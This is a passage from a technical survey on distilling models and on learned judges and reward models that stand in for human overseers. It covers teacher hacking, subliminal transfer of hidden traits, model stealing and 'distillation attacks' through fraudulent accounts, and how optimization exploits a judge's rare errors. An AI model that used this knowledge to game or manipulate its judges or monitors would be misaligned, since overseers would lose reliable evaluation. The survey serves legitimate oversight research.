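Agreement can also be high without any copying. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues point out that a model with 75% accuracy must agree with a model with 95% accuracy on at least 70% of questions, even if the two are unrelated. As a control, they trained a second student in the same way on a different teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from accuracy alone.

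The first teacher model was an easy target, a small network that reads handwritten digits. It was trained on only 200 images, so it made many errors. Given enough examples, a student model of the same design gave the teacher's answer on over 99% of new images. The student's largest training set added about 700,000 images to the standard 60,000.

Networks that sort photographs into 100 categories were much harder to copy. Such a network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the noise ceiling is 100%. A student of the same design as its teacher stayed below 80% agreement on new images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to its training data. When the teacher averaged the predictions of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. The control students often did nearly as well, so much of this agreement came from both models being right.

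These students had enough capacity, since a student with the teacher's exact weights would have matched it perfectly. More varied images helped only slightly. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to optimization, because training failed to find weights that matched the teacher even on the training images. When they distorted the images heavily, a student agreed with its teacher on only 60% of its training images. In a smaller network, increasing the passes through the data from 300 to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images from 79% to 83%.

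The student's initial weights made a large difference. When they were a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, with a 37.5% share for the teacher's, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the training images. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student converged to a worse solution.

A learning curve can therefore flatten because of the training method, as well as because of noise, missing information or limited capacity. Measuring how often the student agrees with its teacher on the training records can reveal this. If the student fails to match its teacher even on those records, it needs a better training method before it needs more records.

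These image classifiers are tiny by current standards, but studies of language models also find that a student's agreement with its teacher can be a poor guide to its task performance. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the wording and meaning of teachers' and students' responses. Distillation made the students more like their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the correlation between this similarity and the students' performance was weak and statistically insignificant.

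In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the method with the highest task success during training, 0.539, had the lowest final agreement with the teacher, 0.573, compared with 0.625 to 0.781 for the other methods. It used about three times as much text from the teacher, which could explain its success, but it didn't succeed by copying the teacher more closely.

### Imitating ChatGPT

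In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned freely available language models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

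Human raters judged about 70% of the best student model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the student models did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse, even when they were trained on more data.

The student models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, then compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first. Because ChatGPT's own answers vary, the second comparison gives a rough noise ceiling, the closest match a student could be expected to reach.

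| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Before imitation | 20 million tokens | 80 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

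The student's agreement with ChatGPT on the use of lists came within two points of ChatGPT's agreement with itself. A researcher who measured fidelity only by features like this would conclude that the copy was almost complete, although many of its answers were wrong.

Data about a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, similar to those in the Natural Questions test. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. Training on the much larger collection of conversations lowered the score from 20 to 15. The survey emulators similarly improved most when their records were closely related to the test questions.

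Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model already knows. The models they trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its caution, and their output became less toxic as they trained on more of those answers. This is encouraging for emulating an overseer, because an emulator that already understands the material as well as she does only has to learn her standards from the training data. But if she relies on knowledge that the emulator lacks, thousands of verdicts may teach it to sound like her without teaching it to find the same flaws.

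### What reasoning traces added

The student models of 2023 were trained mostly on finished answers. Since 2025, much of the work on distillation has used reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. With traces, the student doesn't have to infer how the teacher reached its answer.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes four generations of public datasets of such traces. The table shows the scores of student models with 7 billion parameters on two mathematics competitions, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming test.

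| Training examples | AIME 2024 (math) | AIME 2025 (math) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The table isn't a true learning curve, because the researchers also improved the selection of questions and changed the teacher. The effect of these changes is clear in the last step, where the dataset grew by only a fifth but the score on AIME 2025 rose by almost 15 points. The researchers found these improvements by running more than 1,000 experiments, with 31,600 examples for each strategy they compared.

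Guha and colleagues tried many ways of checking and filtering the teacher's answers, and none improved the students significantly. Mistakes in these traces were apparently too rare or too harmless to matter much, although Sriraman and colleagues' noisy-expert theorem shows that a teacher's mistakes can make behavior cloning exponentially harder in the worst case.

Other experiments changed only the amount of data. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, on random subsets of one collection. Going from 16,500 to 88,900 examples raised its average accuracy on five tests from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

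*SWE-Master* (2026) extends the method to agents that fix software problems over many steps. The student solved 6.2% of the problems with no demonstrations and 57.8% with 60,000, while the number of steps it needed per problem fell from 115 to about 94. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, then began to flatten beyond 48,000. *SWE-Master* calls this a saturation point for behavior cloning. But the flattening doesn't show that the student had become as much like its teacher as possible, because the paper measures success at the task, which has no noise ceiling in the sense used for fidelity.

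Developers can also ask the teacher to solve the same problem several times. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), training on eight verified solutions per question instead of one raised the average score from 50.5 to 55.2. However, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, built seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million solutions and found that adding new problems helped more than adding solutions to the same problems. This fits the results on excitation, since a second solution to an old problem reveals less about how the teacher handles unfamiliar problems than a solution to a new one does.

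In an autocurriculum, the student's performance determines which problems it trains on next, so the teacher doesn't have to demonstrate what the student can already do. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that when the models are deterministic, this can require exponentially fewer demonstrations than ordinary cloning on a fixed set of demonstrations, the method that Foster and colleagues analyzed.

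### How much data commercial copiers have collected

Published experiments use up to a few million examples, but companies that copy competitors' models have reportedly collected far more. Three Chinese AI companies drew over 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A single campaign that Anthropic disclosed in September involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report.

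According to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese companies have collected billions of tokens from several American models across millions of exchanges since late 2024. The advisory gives only orders of magnitude.

These counts show how much data the copiers took, which may be more or less than a good copy needs. The copiers also wanted particular abilities, such as reasoning and coding, and had little reason to reproduce every one of Claude's responses. Still, a single reviewer produces far less data. At 5,000 verdicts a year, a reviewer would need 3,200 years to produce 16 million, and 12 years to match even the 60,000 demonstrations in *SWE-Master*.

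### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested whether the best teacher produces the best student. They paired 11 teachers with five students. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 math problems, and in each pairing, the student trained on that teacher's solutions. The table shows average scores on four math tests for some of the teachers and two of the students.

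| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 3 billion parameters | Student with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 18.2 | 54.1 |

The smaller student model learned more from Qwen-3-8B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and outscored Qwen-3-8B by almost nine points. The larger student did better with DeepSeek-R1. Both students did poorly with GPT-OSS-120B, probably because its way of reasoning was too unfamiliar.

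Yang and colleagues found that the ratio of a solution's average word rank to its average surprisal is a better guide than the teacher's score, with lower ratios being better. A word's rank is its position among all possible words, ordered by the probability the student gave them before training. Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of its own probability.

If the student ranks the next word first with a probability of 90%, the ratio for that word is about 9.5, because the student has almost nothing to learn from it. A word ranked 50th with a probability of 0.1% has a ratio of about 7.2, because it is informative but unfamiliar to the student. A word ranked third with a probability of 5% has a ratio of 1. Solutions with many such words teach the student something new that it can learn. Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with how well the solutions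 worked as training data.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the same problem under more controlled conditions. They distilled language models from scratch on ordinary web text, using the teacher's full probabilities. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and training used up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c0) × [1 + (L_T / (d1 × L̃_S))^(1/f1)]^(−c1 × f1) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

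L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's average surprisals on real text, so they measure how well each model predicts the text rather than how closely the student matches the teacher. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens in its distillation data. L̃_S is the loss a student of that size would have reached by training on the same amount of real text without a teacher. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

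The last factor is an ordinary learning curve. As D_S grows, the term with B shrinks toward zero but the term with A remains, so a student of fixed size reaches a plateau no matter how much of the teacher's output it trains on. If the student's size and data both grow without limit, its loss approaches L_T.

The middle factors describe how the teacher's strength affects the student's ability to imitate it. They grow as L_T falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The part in square brackets switches gradually between two power laws, centered where L_T / L̃_S equals d1.

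A stronger teacher produces a worse student when the imitation term rises by more than the teacher's loss, L_T, falls. Suppose a developer switches from a teacher with a loss of 2.4 to one with a loss of 2.2, and the imitation term rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The student's loss then rises from 2.50 to 2.55. Small students and students with little data reach this point with weaker teachers because their imitation term is already large.

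The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used to fit it. But because all its terms are positive, it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, even though some students in the experiments outperformed their teachers.

According to Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss. Their teachers all had similar designs and learned from the same kind of text. Yang and colleagues used teachers from different developers that reasoned in different styles, which may explain why they found a teacher's score to be a poor guide.

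Busbridge and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is their most important result for emulation because it shows how closely the two agree. The divergence increased with the teacher's ability in every case, so even when a better teacher produced a student that predicted text better, the student was a less faithful copy. An overseer who applies subtler distinctions will probably also be harder to emulate, and scoring the emulator on how often its verdicts are correct could miss the loss of fidelity.

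### Teacher hacking

Sometimes the teacher is an imperfect copy of something else. For example, a small AI judge may learn from a larger judge that learned from human ratings, when the small judge's developer ultimately wants it to match the human raters. The student can then become more like its teacher but less like the original, which here is the human raters. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher hacking.

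Researchers built a chain of three models: an oracle that stood for the truth, a teacher that learned from the oracle's responses, and a student that learned from the teacher's probabilities. In one experiment, the models summarized news articles. The researchers tracked the student's KL divergence from both the teacher and the oracle as the student made 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's responses.

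The student model kept getting closer to the teacher model. It also got closer to the oracle at first, but later moved away. This reversal didn't happen when the teacher generated new responses for every training pass, or when the student generated the responses and the teacher supplied the probabilities.

The variety of the data explains much of the difference. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of responses fixed but used a fifth as many prompts, with five responses to each. The student approached the teacher at almost the same rate as before but ended up further from the oracle. When they used all the prompts, training on two or three responses to each instead of one brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

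Most developers have no oracle to compare with, but they may still be able to detect teacher hacking by tracking the student's distance to the teacher. Plotted against training time on logarithmic axes, this distance followed a straight line when the student trained on fresh responses, but with fixed data it left the line at around the point where teacher hacking began.

A few training passes through fixed data are safe. Tiapkin and colleagues saw no harm from one to three passes, and the student models in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* kept improving until the fifth. This matters for emulating people because they can't write new answers for every pass. Someone training an emulator on a reviewer's verdicts can limit the number of passes and ask her to judge a wide variety of changes.

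A closer match to the reviewer is an improvement by definition if the goal is to reproduce her judgments. But if her judgments are a proxy for something else, such as whether the code is safe, there is a risk that the emulator will learn her blind spots after it has learned most of what she gets right.

### Subliminal learning

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up a preference that those outputs don't show. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It breaks the assumption behind counting examples, which is that each one provides information about the behavior it shows. Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except three-digit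 numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy sometimes acquired the preference for that animal, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

A short calculation shows how this can happen when the student and the teacher start from the same weights. Let g be the gradient of a loss that is low when a model shows the trait. One training step with a small step size ε reduces this loss and changes the teacher's weights by −ε g. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on that input change by about −ε J g.

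The student now takes one small step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

−η ε Jᵀ J g

where η is the size of the step. The effect on the trait loss is this change multiplied by g, which gives

−η ε |J g|²

A square can't be negative, so the trait loss either goes down, moving the student toward the trait, or stays the same, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

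The student in the experiment learned the trait from data with no examples about it, so the number of such examples doesn't limit how much a student learns about a trait. A developer who removes every mention of a trait from the training data can't be sure the trait won't carry over, at least between models with the same starting weights.

The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be far too small to notice. It also covers only one small step. Over long training, the way the outputs respond to the weights changes, and the product can change sign. When Stanton and colleagues started students from the same random weights as their teacher, agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students with different starting weights. The teachers in the number experiments got their preference from an instruction rather than a change in weights, so the calculation applies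 to them only loosely.

The effect seems fragile in practice. Nief and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits its complexity. Before training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favorite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

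The effect also depended on the surrounding text. The student trained at rank 32 had seen Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name, before every list. Without that instruction, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect came from how the correction acted on the name "Qwen". They saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behavior. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in some of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depend on LoRA. A person and an emulator share no weights, so the effect should not occur between them. But an AI judge trained on the outputs of another copy of the same model could inherit biases that nobody would find by reading the data.

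### What queries can reveal about a language model

The experiments don't show whether well-chosen questions could determine a language model's behavior with a manageable amount of data. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) prove that they can for models with a simple structure called low rank.

A language model defines a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability the model assigns to that continuation after that beginning. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others as weighted sums. A language model has low rank if this number is small.

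A hidden Markov model is the standard example. It moves at random between a few hidden states and produces a word at each step. If it has 10 states, the beginning of a text affects what follows only through the probabilities of being in each state. So every row of the table is a mixture of the same 10 rows, and the table's rank is at most 10, even though it has an enormous number of entries.

Liu and Moitra give an efficient algorithm that learns any low-rank model from conditional queries, in which the learner chooses a beginning and sees how the model continues it. At each position in the text, the algorithm looks for a barycentric spanner, a small set of beginnings whose rows can represent all the others using only weights between −1 and 1. These small weights limit how much errors in the estimated rows grow when the algorithm combines them.

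The approach resembles Angluin's L*, but it needs only the model's continuations and no counterexamples. In exchange, the copy has to solve a harder problem than usual whenever it generates text, which takes extra computation.

The theorem assumes low rank, and a commercial language model may not be close enough to low rank for the algorithm to be practical. A copy that approximates the overall distribution very well can still be wrong about what follows a rare beginning, so it could miss a secret trigger, as with the combination lock.

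## Learned judges that stand in for human or model overseers

AI developers already use emulators as proxy overseers. A reward model or AI judge scores large numbers of outputs that no person will read, and developers use the scores to select outputs or train other models. Emulating an overseer in this way is harder than emulating survey respondents or chess players, because the judge has to stay accurate while another system searches for outputs that it scores highly.

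### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Overseers usually provide the training data by comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r, for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that the overseer prefers the first answer:

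P(first preferred) = e^(r1) / (e^(r1) + e^(r2))

Training adjusts the weights to minimize log loss on the overseer's actual choices.

Suppose the model scores one answer 2 and the other 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that the overseer prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if she does and 1.31 if she prefers the second. The loss changes with each score at a rate equal to the probability the formula gave to the answer she didn't choose. If she chooses the first answer, a step of that size moves the scores to 2.27 and 0.73, which raises the predicted chance that she prefers it to 82%. If she chooses the second, the step is larger and lowers that chance to 39%. In a real network, the step changes weights used to score every answer, so it also changes the scores of answers she has never seen.

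The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its result. A reward model can therefore rank answers without indicating whether any of them is acceptable.

### Using a language model as a judge

A developer can also prompt a language model for a verdict on an answer. The prompt contains the answer, a rubric listing the criteria, and sometimes a second answer for comparison. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function from an item and its context to a verdict, and describes how developers came to use the verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards.

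The fidelity of a prompted judge depends on how well the prompt describes the overseer's standards. Fine-tuning on recorded verdicts can teach a judge standards that nobody has written down. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often prefer fine-tuned judges because they outperform prompted frontier models at a smaller size and resist common biases better. If the recorded verdicts come from a stronger AI judge, the fine-tuned judge is a distilled copy of it.

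AI judges are also inconsistent. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini flipped 8% of its verdicts when sampled at a temperature of 1, so even a perfect copy of this judge could not be expected to match it 100% of the time.

### How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

Much of the research on this question builds on an experiment at OpenAI. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the ground truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

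Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster, but the larger ones didn't need much less data to start improving. Gao and colleagues warn that other results at OpenAI contradicted this last finding. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't raise it.

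Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. A model with 70 billion parameters made the choices in place of a human. They tested the reward models by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far the picked answers exceeded the average answer in true reward, at the best value of n up to 8,192.

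This gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that relationship were exact, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by 41%, and going from 1,000 to a trillion would double it. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. M and √M fitted much worse in every setting.

They explain the slow growth with a simple argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If answer quality follows a normal distribution and a comparison gives no information about other answers, a judge can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of k draws is at most about √(2 log k) standard deviations above average, which is 3.9 for 2,000 answers and 5.4 for two million. The argument leaves out generalization from one answer to similar ones, which is the main reason to train a reward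 model, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the argument explains the slow growth.

The curve also depends on how the dataset grew. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains therefore came from a wider range of prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might have added less. Random errors in the labels did little damage. When about a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones, the gain followed the same trend, though less closely.

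Some developers use AI judges to enlarge their datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify some comparisons under a strict protocol, and language-model judges guided by these human preferences label many others. The developers repeatedly train a reward model and then collect more examples of the kind it gets wrong. The AI labels are emulated human judgments, so relying on them risks teacher hacking.

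### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Well-chosen comparisons can replace many more ordinary ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters using choices from a simulated human, which was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the standard method, the simulated human compares only answers from the original language model, and the developer then fits a reward model to those choices and trains the language model against it. The new method updates the language model and the fitted reward model after every 64 choices, so later comparisons use answers from the improved model.

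The method also selects informative pairs of answers. The reward model has 100 additional output networks that start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and the simulated human compares the two whose predicted winner varies most across the networks. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Choosing between "positive" and "Neutral." shows how the overseer reads the comment, while choosing between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal almost nothing.

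With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched the standard method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a 1,000-fold reduction at one million choices, but this assumes the standard method's curve can be extended to a billion choices, 5,000 times further than they measured. They scored each method by how often the simulated human preferred the trained model's answers, so the tenfold reduction reflects improvements in training as well as in the choice of comparisons. The simulated human also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which real people don't.

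### What inattentive comparisons cannot reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a nearly even vote means that two answers are about equally good. But the vote can also be even because the overseers missed a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases by writing

log odds of preferring the first answer = h + a × D

Here D is how much better the overseer would judge the first answer to be after full consideration, a is her attention to the difference, and h covers habits such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

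Suppose D is 1 and h is 0. With an attention of 1, the overseer chooses the better answer 73% of the time, and with an attention of 0.1, only 52.5% of the time. Even if the size of the difference is known, finding out which answer is better with an error probability of at most q takes at least

n ≥ 2(1 − 2q)² / (aD × tanh(aD/2))

independent comparisons, whatever the method. For an error probability of 5%, this is 4 comparisons at an attention of 1, 325 at 0.1 and about 32,400 at 0.01. When attention is low, cutting it by a factor of ten multiplies the data needed by about 100. Giving an overseer more time or better tools could therefore be worth far more than collecting more of her quick votes.

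Even unlimited votes would leave some ambiguity. Log odds of 0.1 could reflect a difference of 1 weighted by an attention of 0.1, or a difference of 0.1 weighted by an attention of 1. A security flaw that overseers rarely notice would therefore look like a trivial one.

Uneven attention can also put the wrong answer first. Suppose overseers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A wins both its comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks B highest, because B's easily noticed advantage over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. No single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the learning curve plateaus. An emulator that predicted each pair separately could match the votes, but it would also copy the overseers' inattention.

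Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Inconsistent cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, versus 2.5% expected by chance. The excess was statistically significant but small, and summarizing each model with a single score lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also combine many people and prompts, which can create cycles even when voters are attentive.

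Disagreement between overseers causes a related problem. If half of them strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, Bradley–Terry gives both answers the same score, just as it would if all the overseers were indifferent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead predict an average value and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two coarse labels solve this, one for whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high one. Adding such labels improved reward models on four datasets where annotators often disagreed.

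An attentive overseer can still be misled by what she is shown. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing such approval to what the evaluator believed she saw. If her beliefs are known, and they vary across the recorded cases in every direction in which possible behavior can vary, her feedback is enough to identify what she values. This requirement for variation resembles the excitation condition in system identification. The work is purely theoretical and leaves open how to build an accurate enough model of a real person's beliefs.

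### Why average fidelity is not enough

Suppose a judge gives its top score to one in 1,000 bad outputs and scores the rest correctly. If an AI system produces 1,000 bad outputs, the chance that at least one gets the top score is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In that case, a bad output will tie for first place or win outright when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring output.

| Bad outputs in the batch | Chance that at least one gets the top score |
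|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Keeping this chance below 1% for a batch of 1,000 requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the judge would have to assess about 300,000 randomly chosen bad outputs without an error. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors are concentrated in one kind of output, a system that finds that kind can exploit it repeatedly.

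Training against the judge has a similar effect. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(s × r), where r is its score and s is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one kind of bad output starts with a probability of 0.1% and its s × r is 7 higher than that of every other output, training raises its probability to 52%.

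A judge can also be right on average across prompts and wrong about the candidates for a particular prompt. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, trained judges to choose the text most like what a particular person would write, using word overlap with that person's real text as the measure of quality. They show that the expected quality of the chosen text is roughly

average quality + ρ × σ × c × √(log n)

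where n is the number of candidates, σ is the spread of their quality, c is a constant and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. If ρ is negative, having more candidates makes the choice worse.

When the task was writing titles for scholarly papers, the scores from a judge trained on everyone's data had an average correlation of 0.24 with true quality. But the correlation was negative for 46% of prompts, and the judge's choices were no better than random. Training a separate judge for each person raised the average correlation to 0.37. On product reviews, however, a quarter of the individual judges gave nearly constant scores, and the individual judges overall chose worse texts than the shared judge did. Zhang and He then had each individual judge predict its own uncertainty during training, which reduced the influence of unpredictable examples. When choosing among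 30 candidates, these judges achieved 51% to 84% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice.

### Overoptimization curves

Overoptimization is what happens when further optimization against a proxy raises the proxy's score but lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues measured it for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Their formulas for the gain in true reward are

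best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original models, so it measures how much optimization has changed the outputs. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly its curve bends downward as d increases.

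The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), where the gain is α² / (4β). The table shows an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates per prompt | Distance d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Halving β would double the highest gain and move the peak to a distance of 4. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Distances cannot be compared across the two methods, because reinforcement learning changes the model much more for the same improvement.

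Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With 90,000 comparisons, the true reward peaked higher for larger reward models. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell. More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no simple formula relating the coefficients to the amount of data. Using a larger language model to write the answers reduced the gain from optimization, but the true reward still peaked at almost the same distance.

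"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy's scores wastes some of the optimization and lowers α. The downward bend comes mostly from distribution shift, because optimization produces outputs unlike those in the comparisons used to train the proxy.

The curves also leave out error from the gap between human judgments and what people actually want, because the experiments used another reward model as the ground truth. The language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

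Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods overoptimize too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well when GPT-4's preferences are used as the ground truth.

Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests optimizing until the KL divergence is about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a typical prompt. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons could consider about ten times as many candidates per prompt.

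### Labeling the outputs that training would favor

One remedy for overoptimization is to collect new human judgments during training, so that overseers see the outputs that now score highly on the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final true reward. Their calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that the distances of the rounds can be added together. Every round requires new labels and another training run.

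In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) instead look for the judge's most dangerous errors before the main training run. Their method, envelope sampling, starts with a model optimized against the uncorrected judge. Experts label a small sample of outputs, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the original model against it.

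The new part is how Dandapanthula and colleagues choose which outputs to label. They assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's scores. For each possible output, they calculate the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within that distance. They rescale these probabilities to sum to one and call the resulting distribution the envelope, from which they sample the outputs to label. In practice, they draw outputs from the model trained against the uncorrected judge and keep each with a probability that is higher for outputs this model rarely produces. They prove that sampling from the envelope minimizes the worst-case value of the part of their error bound that depends on how well the sample covers the outputs of possible trained models.

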